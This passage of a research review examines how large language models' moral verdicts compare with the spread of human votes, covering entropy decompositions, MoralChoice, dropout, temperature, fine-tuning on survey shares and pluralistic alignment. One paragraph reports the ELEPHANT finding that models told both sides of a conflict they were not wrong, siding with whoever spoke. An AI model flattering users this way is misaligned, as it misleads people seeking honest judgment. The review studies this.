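Here the pooled entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy within each order is 0, so the inconsistency is 1 bit. A model that was really undecided would split about 10 to 10 in each order. Its pooled entropy would also be 1 bit, but all of it would come from within the orders.

The table shows only how the model answers when given a list of options. To find out what it would say without one, the researcher can ask it to answer in its own words and have a second model record the verdict, as Huang did. If the verdict is "acceptable" in 19 of 20 such answers, the apparent division came from the format.

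Changing the prompt can expose false certainty as well as false division. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in three identical runs on 96% of dilemmas. But when the researchers moved the same instructions to the system message, 39% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 dilemmas changed. Someone who had used only one of these prompts would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was certain about nearly all the dilemmas.

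It helps to know how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. Across the four models in the study, small edits such as removing a sentence or changing the weather altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the prompt unchanged did. The edits therefore had no detectable effect of their own. Third-person retellings changed far more verdicts than repetition can explain.

A further test is to present the same conflict from the other party's side. In about half of cases, the models in *ELEPHANT* told both parties they weren't wrong. Pooling the two answers would make such a model look divided over who was at fault, when it had sided with whoever was speaking.

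### Ask people whether the case was clear

A model can also look overconfident because voters fill a gap in the story in different ways. For example, voters on the original story may split 60 to 40 because only some of them assume the narrator had promised to pay. A model that always assumes there was no promise may answer "acceptable" 95% of the time.

The researcher can ask a new group of voters whether the story gave them enough information and what they assumed. Dillion and colleagues' participants, for example, rated how confusing each scenario was. If many voters mention the promise, the researcher can write two versions, one with a promise and one without, and show both to people and the model. If people then split 92 to 8 on the version without a promise, and the model still answers "acceptable" 95% of the time, the mismatch came from the missing fact. If people still split 60 to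 40, the diagnosis of overconfidence stands.

### Which models were unsure on MoralChoice

MoralChoice was an early attempt to separate inconsistency from uncertainty on a large scale. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models its 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios. They used three kinds of question, each with the two actions in both orders, which makes six forms. For each form they drew five answers on a clear scenario and ten on an ambiguous one, at temperature 1. The share of answers that choose an action is its action likelihood. Averaging over the forms gives

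p(action) = (1/6) Σ p(action | form)

They then calculated the average entropy within the forms, to measure uncertainty, and the inconsistency between forms. They counted a model as uncertain if its average entropy was above 0.7 bits, about the entropy of an 80 to 20 split.

On the clear scenarios, most models chose the sensible action. Six small ones looked unsure, for two different reasons:

| Models that looked unsure on clear scenarios | What the separation showed |
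|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 | Firm within each form, but the answer changed with the form |
| Google's Flan-T5 Small; BigScience's BLOOMZ 560M and 1.1B | Unsure in every form |

Only the second group fits the definition of false division, and none of its models has much more than a billion parameters. Larger models sometimes firmly chose the wrong action. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game, and at least seven preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon.

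Most models showed no clear preference on the ambiguous scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude, showed one in most cases. The average entropy of these seven across the pooled question forms was about 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave them leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. There were no human votes on these scenarios, so the results can't show whether the models were more decisive than people.

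The scoring can also wrongly make refusals look like indecision. If a model gave no valid answer to any query in one form, Scherrer and colleagues set its likelihood for that form to 0.5. A model that always chose the same action in four forms and refused to answer in the other two would therefore get (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 6, or 83%, for that action, even though it never chose the other one. Leaving the refusals out and reporting them separately avoids this.

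### What newer models do

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that newer models are much more decisive on the same material. They gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models and collected 60 answers per scenario. For closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers came within 10 points of an even split between the two actions on only about 6% of a subset of scenarios, compared with 17% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most models preferred the action that followed the moral rule, and newer releases usually did so more strongly.

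Sauter and Schirmer also collected some of the missing human votes by surveying 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw one of four versions of each scenario, so each version got about 33 answers. On the basic version, people's answers were within 20 points of an even split on 60% of scenarios. The answers from the GPT models and the two Claude 4.5 models were that close to even on 20% or fewer.

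By these figures, a predictor that always answers 50/50 would be at most 20 points off on 12 of the 20 scenarios and at most 50 points off on the other eight, so its average distance from people's judgments couldn't exceed 0.32. Eleven of the 22 models had a larger average distance than that, including GPT-5.1 at 0.41 and GPT-4.1 at 0.37. GPT-4o Mini, which most often fell on the same side as people, was at 0.27.

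People chose to break the rule 57% of the time on average and most models usually didn't, which explains some of the distance between them. The survey is also small, 86% of participants had a European background, and participants were told to follow their first intuition. But the survey supports the view that recent models are overconfident on these dilemmas, at least compared with this group.

Two of the older small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, were near an even split about as often as people were. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to noise, because the two models matched people's preference (for the rule, against it or neither) on only 30% to 35% of scenarios, about as often as guessing among the three categories would. Llama 2's refusals and invalid answers may also have contributed. It gave far more of them than any other model, and Sauter and Schirmer kept the rule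 that scores an unanswered form as 0.5.

### Details that should and shouldn't matter

The three other versions of each scenario each add a morally relevant detail. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One version mentions the further deaths this would prevent, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages the reader's own family.

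Adding details about consequences, vivid suffering or a personal relationship made people more willing to break the rule, by 8, 11 and 12 points respectively. Nearly all the models shifted in the same direction, but consequences had the largest effect on most of them. So a changed verdict isn't always a sign of instability. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were rarely close to an even split on the basic scenarios, yet they often reversed their choice when the added details concerned consequences or suffering.

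Models can still shift their answers by the wrong amount. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's choices shifted moderately when they read about the harm a ban would prevent, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Sauter and Schirmer tested two models with reasoning, and it made little difference.

Adding irrelevant details is a cleaner test of instability, because the verdict should stay the same. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated anecdotes, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They tested GPT-4.1 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and averaged the results over both orders of the options. On MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, the anecdotes changed the probability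 of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of anecdote.

The largest effect on the clear scenarios was in Llama 3.2 3B, where unpleasant anecdotes reduced the probability of choosing the right action by 30 points from its level with no anecdote. Compared with neutral anecdotes, however, unpleasant ones never lowered that probability by more than 9 points in any model. At least 20 of Llama's 30 points must therefore have come from adding an anecdote of any kind, and the extra text may simply have made the model worse at following the question.

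This could be false division brought on by a longer prompt. If the model chose the right action 95% of the time without an anecdote, a 30-point drop would leave it at 65%. But the average would also be 65% if the model became firmly wrong on some scenarios and stayed right on the others. Distinguishing between these would require the results for individual scenarios. The effects on GPT-4.1 were smaller. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to it.

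Researchers can check a model's divided answers by adding a neutral anecdote to the case and, separately, a relevant fact. If the anecdote changes the model's verdict as much as the fact does, the divided answers are poor evidence that the case is difficult for the model.

### Certainty about self-driving-car dilemmas

Kwon and colleagues measured models' certainty on individual dilemmas, which can't be determined from average effects. They used 32 open models and 9,000 self-driving-car dilemmas, 1,000 for each of nine attributes. They began each model's reply with the word "Case" and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They defined confidence as the squared difference between these probabilities, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty.

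Confidence varied more between models than between attributes. Most Gemma models were very confident whatever the dilemma was about, while Llama models tended to be much less so. The strength of people's preferences depends far more on the attribute. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured saving more lives, for example, but had only a weak preference between staying on course and swerving.

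That comparison is imprecise, because a weak average preference (a low AMCE) doesn't show that people were unsure about each dilemma. A model's confidence needn't reflect a moral preference either, since a model that always answered "1" would be equally confident about every attribute. Kwon and colleagues repeated part of the study with the labels "Option A" and "Option B", but didn't report swapping the two groups' labels.

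They also split entropy into two parts, as in the example with the 40 answers, but across dilemmas instead of question orders:

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information

Conditional entropy is the average entropy of the answers to single dilemmas. Total entropy is the entropy of the average probabilities. The difference, mutual information, shows how much the answer depends on which dilemma the model is given. Here are three invented models, each with two dilemmas:

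| Probability of "1" on each dilemma | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The model in the first row strongly favours one answer on each dilemma, and the two answers differ. The second model has no clear preference on either dilemma. The third also strongly favours one answer on each, but it may only be responding to the option's label rather than its content.

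### Does added randomness reproduce disagreement?

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word influences the processing of the others). Developers normally use dropout only in training, but the team kept it on while the models answered. With a dropout rate of 10%, the distance from people's nine average effects fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama 3.1 70B, for example, and rose from 0.958 to 1.066 for Qwen2.5 14B.

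The increase in total entropy with dropout came almost entirely from mutual information. Conditional entropy hardly changed, though it should have risen if dropout had made the models more undecided about individual dilemmas.

A weaker preference for one label would produce this pattern. Moving from the third row of the table to the first raises total entropy and mutual information and leaves conditional entropy unchanged. Some of the distances also fit this explanation. Kwon and colleagues followed Takemoto's setup, and Oh and Demberg found that this setup divided the attributes unevenly between the labels. With that imbalance, a model that always chose one label would have a distance of roughly 2, compared with about 1.1 for random choice. Qwen3 1.7B improved the most, from 1.81 to 1.30, and Qwen2.5 3B went from 1.66 to 1.16. Both moved closer to random choice but did not beat it. Ten of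 the 32 models beat random choice without dropout, and 11 did with it.

Label preferences are a less likely explanation for Llama 3.1 70B, which was already well below 1.1. Its exaggerated preferences probably became milder, as Kwon and colleagues suggest. Random answers shrink every average effect, which brings exaggerated ones closer to people's.

But random answers affect clear cases as well as contested ones. Suppose a model always gives the majority verdict, and people split 60 to 40 on one case and 97 to 3 on another. The model's distances from the human splits are 0.40 and 0.03, averaging 0.215. If half of its answers become random, it splits 75 to 25 on both cases, and the distances become 0.15 and 0.22, averaging 0.185. The model now matches people better on average, but it is falsely divided on the clear case and still gives the same split on both.

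Kwon and colleagues noticed that dropout could worsen the match on age and on people versus pets, two of the attributes on which people's preferences are strongest. They also had three people judge 100 dilemmas that Qwen3 1.7B had answered. Dropout reduced the mean squared error between the model and the average human choice from 0.37 to 0.26, but the model still did worse than a constant prediction of 50%, whose error can't exceed 0.25.

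The evidence so far is that dropout softens extreme averages, and perhaps weakens label preferences, rather than capturing disagreement. But if each run uses a different random set of weights, a model could be confident in every run and still change its answer between runs, and the reported conditional entropy might miss that. Repeating each dilemma many times would show whether this happens. With enough human votes on the same dilemmas, researchers could also check whether dropout makes the model's answers more varied mainly where people disagree.

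### Overconfidence has more evidence

Overconfidence on contested cases is far better documented than false division. It appears in the advice scenarios, Sauter and Schirmer's survey, Russo and colleagues' forum dilemmas and the choices between kidney patients, and it affects recent models from several developers.

There is little direct evidence that models' own verdicts exaggerate disagreement on settled cases. The clearest examples are the three tiny models that were unsure in every form of MoralChoice's clear questions. Llama 3.2 3B's reaction to anecdotes may be another. Sauter and Schirmer observed that models were often more cautious than people on settled scenarios at first, then shifted a lot when the context changed, but a cautious model leans towards one action and needn't give split answers. Sharma and colleagues' results are evidence against false division in more capable models,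 whose verdicts on fairly clear forum posts were, if anything, slightly more concentrated than people's.

False division is easier to find in models' predictions about people. For example, the models in Liu and colleagues' study, and one in Pastor and Oostdijk's, predicted more even splits than people's answers showed. A model could therefore be overconfident in its own verdicts and still overestimate how much people disagree.

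Researchers have also had fewer chances to detect false division, because showing that nearly everyone agrees requires many votes. The forum posts in ETHICS have enough votes for a good test, but researchers would need to collect repeated answers to them from current models.

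## Bringing a model's verdicts closer to the human spread

Researchers have tried to reduce overconfidence by changing a model's input, its method of selecting answers and its training. On the forum dilemmas, varying the values in the prompt produced the largest improvement. Pooling ten models helped a little, and persona prompts mostly didn't help.

### Giving each answer different values

Russo and colleagues call their method Dynamic Moral Profiling. People may reach different verdicts on the same story because they care about different things, so the method starts each of the model's answers from a different set of values. It has four steps:

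1. Count how often people's comments mention each value on the list of 60, across the whole dataset. Call these overall frequencies G₀.
2. Estimate a separate set of frequencies for each topic, since people may cite different values about money than about friendship. The formula is Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), where t is the topic. The concentration α, set to 10, controls how closely each topic stays to the overall frequencies.
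3. For each human vote on a dilemma, draw a few values at random from its topic's frequencies and give them weights that add up to 1. This is a profile.
4. Put the profile in the prompt, tell the model to judge entirely by it, and ask for a verdict. The share of "acceptable" answers over all the profiles is the model's verdict distribution.

In the brother's case, one profile might give most weight to family and compassion, and another to autonomy and child welfare. The first could lead the model to condemn the refusal and the second to accept it. If paying meant missing the rent, both might lead it to answer "acceptable". So in principle, the model's answers should split more on contested cases than on clear ones, even though the profiles contain no verdicts.

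The average gap between the model's and the voters' share of "acceptable" verdicts was 8 percentage points, down from 22 for the pool of models, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. In the most contested band, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The reasons also became more varied, as the ten values the models mentioned most made up 51.3% of value mentions, down from 81.6%.

The figure for contested cases looks too good. With 32 votes and 32 answers per case, even a perfect model would be about 10 points off on them, and a model that gave each answer at random with even odds would be about 8 points off. Pooling answers from several runs would reduce the perfect model's gap only to about 7 points.

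The profiles also drew on comments about the dilemmas in the test, so the test wasn't fully independent, although one dilemma's comments can't have shifted a topic's frequencies much. Russo and colleagues therefore tried the method on 300 new dilemmas that they hadn't used to build the list of values. The gap still fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% improvement. This result is the better estimate of what the method can do.

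They also tested other concentrations on the original dilemmas, with ten runs of each:

| Concentration α | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 14.2 |

If these results guided the choice of 10, the 8-point gap is somewhat inflated. The concentration's large effect is also odd. In a standard fit, a concentration of 10 has the same influence as ten extra mentions of values. A topic with 100 dilemmas would have about 3,200 comments, so raising the concentration from 1 to 50 should hardly change the topic's frequencies. The results would make more sense if the program drew each topic's frequencies at random around the overall ones, without fitting them to the topic's comments. The profiles would then contain nothing specific to the topic, and the gain would come from varying the values in roughly human proportions. Giving each dilemma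 the profiles of a different topic would test this explanation.

Variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. Russo and colleagues built similar profiles from six broad moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, but these did no better than the existing methods. They didn't report a version that drew from the 60 values with equal probability, which would have shown whether the human frequencies matter.

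### Why temperature can't correct a wrong majority

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's odds more even, takes much less work. If a model gives "acceptable" a 95% probability in the brother's case, its odds are 19 to 1. A temperature of about 7.3 reduces them to 1.5 to 1, matching the human split of 60 to 40.

Like dropout, the same temperature would make the model's answers too divided on clear cases. For example, 97% of people accept the refusal in the version where paying means missing the rent. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 99% there, the temperature would lower it to 65%.

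Temperature also cannot change which verdict the model gives the higher probability. If only 40% of people called the refusal acceptable, raising the temperature could bring the model's 95% down towards 50% but never below it. The model would always be at least 10 points too high, and "acceptable" would remain its more probable verdict even though most people didn't choose it.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared temperature with further training. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, and the data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. These are the average earth mover's distances:

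| Method | Distance from people | Human answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 | None |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 | A sample of questions |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 | Every question, including those it predicts |
| Training on people's shares | 0.13, on unseen questions | The training questions |

The third method isn't practical, because anyone who already has people's answers doesn't need a prediction. But it shows the limit of adjusting temperature. Even when the method used those answers, the adjustment left half the original distance, partly because it can't reorder the options.

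### Training on the shares

Training can move a model past an even split between two verdicts. Jo trained the model on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each verdict, with cross-entropy as the loss. If p is people's share for one verdict and q is the model's, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's log odds is q − p. Training therefore lowers a model's share from 95% until it matches people's share, whether that is 60% or 40%. If the labels recorded only the majority verdict, training would move the model towards 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

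Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, did this on a larger scale, with 3,229 survey questions and the answers of many American subgroups. They tested four models on questions about other topics. For Llama 3 70B, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. An even split over the options would score 0.178, and the best possible score, given sampling error, was 0.031. The prompt therefore closed 27% of the gap between those two scores, and training closed 57%. The trained model did about as well on a survey from a different organisation (0.096). Size mattered little after training, since a model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.106 on the first set of questions.

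Side effects were harder to predict. In Jo's study, training on opinion questions lowered the model's scores on most topics in a test of general knowledge, perhaps because the questions and the test both use lettered options. Training on *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess popular answers to questions such as what people read besides books, raised those scores. But it also made the model cut off about a third of its short stories early and leave the punchlines out of its jokes. Jo tested only one very small model, and larger ones may be less affected, but a developer would need to check a model's other abilities as well as how closely it matches human answers.

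Jo also trained the model on one survey topic at a time and found that this nearly always improved its fit on the others. For instance, training on questions about politics improved its fit on questions about trust in institutions. None of the data concerned detailed moral dilemmas, so it is unclear whether training on attitude surveys would help with a case like the brother's.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, including survey responses, poems and random draws, and trained models on part of the collection. Each training example contains a description of the task, then several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. Its first prediction has to cover the whole range of plausible answers, and later ones can use the earlier answers.

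They tested three models on seven unseen datasets. Compared with the same models before any assistant training, their method gave a better fit in 10 of 21 comparisons, no significant difference in 10 and a worse fit in one. These are the average Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are squares of the distance used earlier:

| Version of the model | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 0.083 |
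| After ordinary assistant training | 0.228 |
| After Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

Most of the difference between the last two rows existed before the assistant training. But the raw models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the ordinary assistant instead of the raw model also gave 0.069, so it can undo the damage from assistant training. However, the tuned models generally do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability.

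### Keeping a minority view during assistant training

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains how assistant training can turn a small preference into near certainty. The usual method rewards responses that raters prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose every response expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than any response expressing the other. Fully optimising this objective then multiplies the odds of the first view by at least exp(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If βΔ is 3, an even split becomes at least 95 to 5. This can happen even when only a slight majority of raters prefer the first view.

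Their remedy is to let the developer set a target share for each view. With two views, the best compromise between the reward and the target is

new odds = (trained odds)¹⁻ᵃ × (target odds)ᵃ

where a runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If training alone leads to 95 to 5 and the target is 60 to 40, setting a to 0.5 gives odds of about 5.3 to 1, or 84%. Unlike a change of temperature, this can reverse the majority if the target is on the other side.

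A second model rates the view each response expresses, and the program compares the ratings with the target. In two preliminary tests, this moved a version of Llama 3 8B towards the target. However, the program pools the ratings over all prompts that involve the same value, so a model could meet a 60 to 40 target by giving one firm verdict on some dilemmas and the opposite on others. Dierking and colleagues consider matching the target across prompts the more natural goal, because they see no need for a model to change its view when someone repeats a request. But this doesn't ensure that the model's verdicts match the human spread on each dilemma.

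An older approach assigns different views to different models. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text from particular communities and combined them with a larger model. To match a population, the system weights each community by its size. This works only if each small model represents its community well, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that suitable text may be hard to collect. When Suh and colleagues tested the system on their survey questions, its distance from people's answers was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 for an even split.

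### Three ways to respond to disagreement

Whether any of these methods improves a model depends on what the model is used for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers together. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully adopt a particular view on request.

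Here is what each would mean for the brother's case, with its 60 to 40 vote:

| Job | A good response | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a survey | "Acceptable" from about 60 of 100 simulated people | Distance from people's shares on each case |
| Advise someone who is undecided | The main reasons on each side, and how far people disagree | Whether it covers the reasonable views |
| Advise someone with firm commitments | A verdict that follows from those commitments | Whether it represents them faithfully |

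A survey simulator should match the split. If it always gave the majority verdict, a researcher would conclude that nobody objects to the refusal.

The same behaviour would be a fault in an adviser. If an adviser answers at random in human proportions, calling the refusal acceptable 60% of the time, someone who asks twice about the same situation will get two different verdicts 48% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of users would accept the refusal after careful thought and 40% wouldn't. The random adviser would agree with a user's considered verdict 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always said "acceptable" would agree 60% of the time. An adviser that found out what the user values before answering could do better than either.

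Variety in advice still has some value, because a popular model that gives everybody the same verdict could push millions of people towards one side of an open question. But random verdicts are a poor way to avoid that, because each user still hears only one side. An adviser that explains both sides, or works from each user's own values, also lets people reach different conclusions, and they will have reasons for them.

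Russo and colleagues tried an Overton version of their method, which merges the answers from several profiles into one. One hundred people each compared five merged answers with ordinary ones. They rated the merged answers as reflecting more perspectives, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but not as significantly more useful. They preferred the merged answer in 51.6% of the 500 comparisons, which is eight more than half. Russo and colleagues report this as statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a simple test of proportions gives a p-value of about 0.5, so there is no good evidence that people preferred the merged answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views, so that no separate model is needed to merge them.

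Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the adviser creates false balance by treating a fringe opinion as a serious rival. Stating how much support each view has would help. In the rent version of the story, for example, the adviser could mention that nearly everyone accepts the refusal.

Steering a model with a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype, and assistant training can make a model harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models failed more often to answer from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answers fitted that side. A little extra training in recognising both sides raised Llama 3.1's ability to follow them from near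 zero to over 90% and largely preserved its default view.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers should state whose judgments define success. A survey's purpose usually determines whose judgments to use, but the choice is much less clear for an adviser, since the forum, the narrator's family and the narrator's country might all split differently over the brother's degree.

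### When the voters are prejudiced

A model that matches the spread of human moral judgments will also match people's prejudices. Suppose 30% of a population thinks a landlord may turn away tenants because of their religion. A model that gives advice in those proportions would tell three in ten landlords that this is fine.

A survey simulator should reproduce the prejudice, because a researcher who wants to know how common it is would be misled by a model that left it out. For a model that gives advice, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest first ruling out unreasonable answers, then matching the spread of human judgments among those that remain. The developer then has to defend the choice of which answers to rule out, which no vote can settle. But a model that follows the majority can also express prejudice. If 60% of people held the prejudiced view, that model would express it every time,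 while one that matched the split would express it 60% of the time. The objection therefore applies to any use of votes as a moral standard, whether or not the model keeps the minority view.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that votes can also be inconsistent when taken together. Suppose three people agree that the narrator ought to pay only if two things are true: the narrator can afford it, and siblings who can afford to help have a duty to do so.

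| | Can afford it | Duty to help if affordable | Ought to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but most people accept each condition and most reject the conclusion. An adviser that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself.

The shares (two thirds, two thirds and one third) don't contradict each other, because they describe a group and not one person. But a simulator that drew each answer separately from those shares would give the majority's inconsistent combination of answers 30% of the time. It needs to draw each simulated person's answers jointly, so that they are consistent with each other. Closely matching the human shares on every question doesn't show that a simulator does this.

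### Verdicts and moral competence

Other critics argue that matching verdicts is the wrong test even when the voters are fair-minded. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A program could perfectly predict people's answers to arithmetic problems without understanding any mathematics, and it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

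They tested moral skill more directly by asking six models and lay people to pick out what mattered in a story, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 published stories, every model did at least as well as the lay people on all five tasks. On 12 new stories with irrelevant details mixed in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than lay people at picking out what mattered, but none of the six models was significantly worse at reaching a conclusion.

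The comparison disadvantaged the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, so the ratings may not have been very sensitive to moral skill. Still, the contrast between the two sets of stories is a reason to doubt results from tidy dilemmas, which researchers mostly use to measure distributional fit.

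Tests of reasoning can also be wrong about models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines a benchmark on which models did poorly and finds that part of the poor result came from the wording and coverage of the marking scheme. It concludes that current models can identify and weigh the considerations in a structured dilemma, though they may still fail in messier situations. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, described on a University of Alabama at Birmingham news page, argues that existing tests do not prove moral competence and proposes how to design better ones.

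Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. By that standard, a model that always called the brother's refusal acceptable could be competent, even though it was 40 points away from the voters.

This is a good argument against treating distributional fit as a general score for moral ability. The measurement can still be useful for advisers, because good advice depends partly on knowing where people disagree. Predicting which sums a class will get wrong is a useful skill for a teacher, even though it differs from being able to do the sums. Similarly, an adviser should predict that people would split close to 60 to 40 on the brother's case, even if its own verdict never changes.
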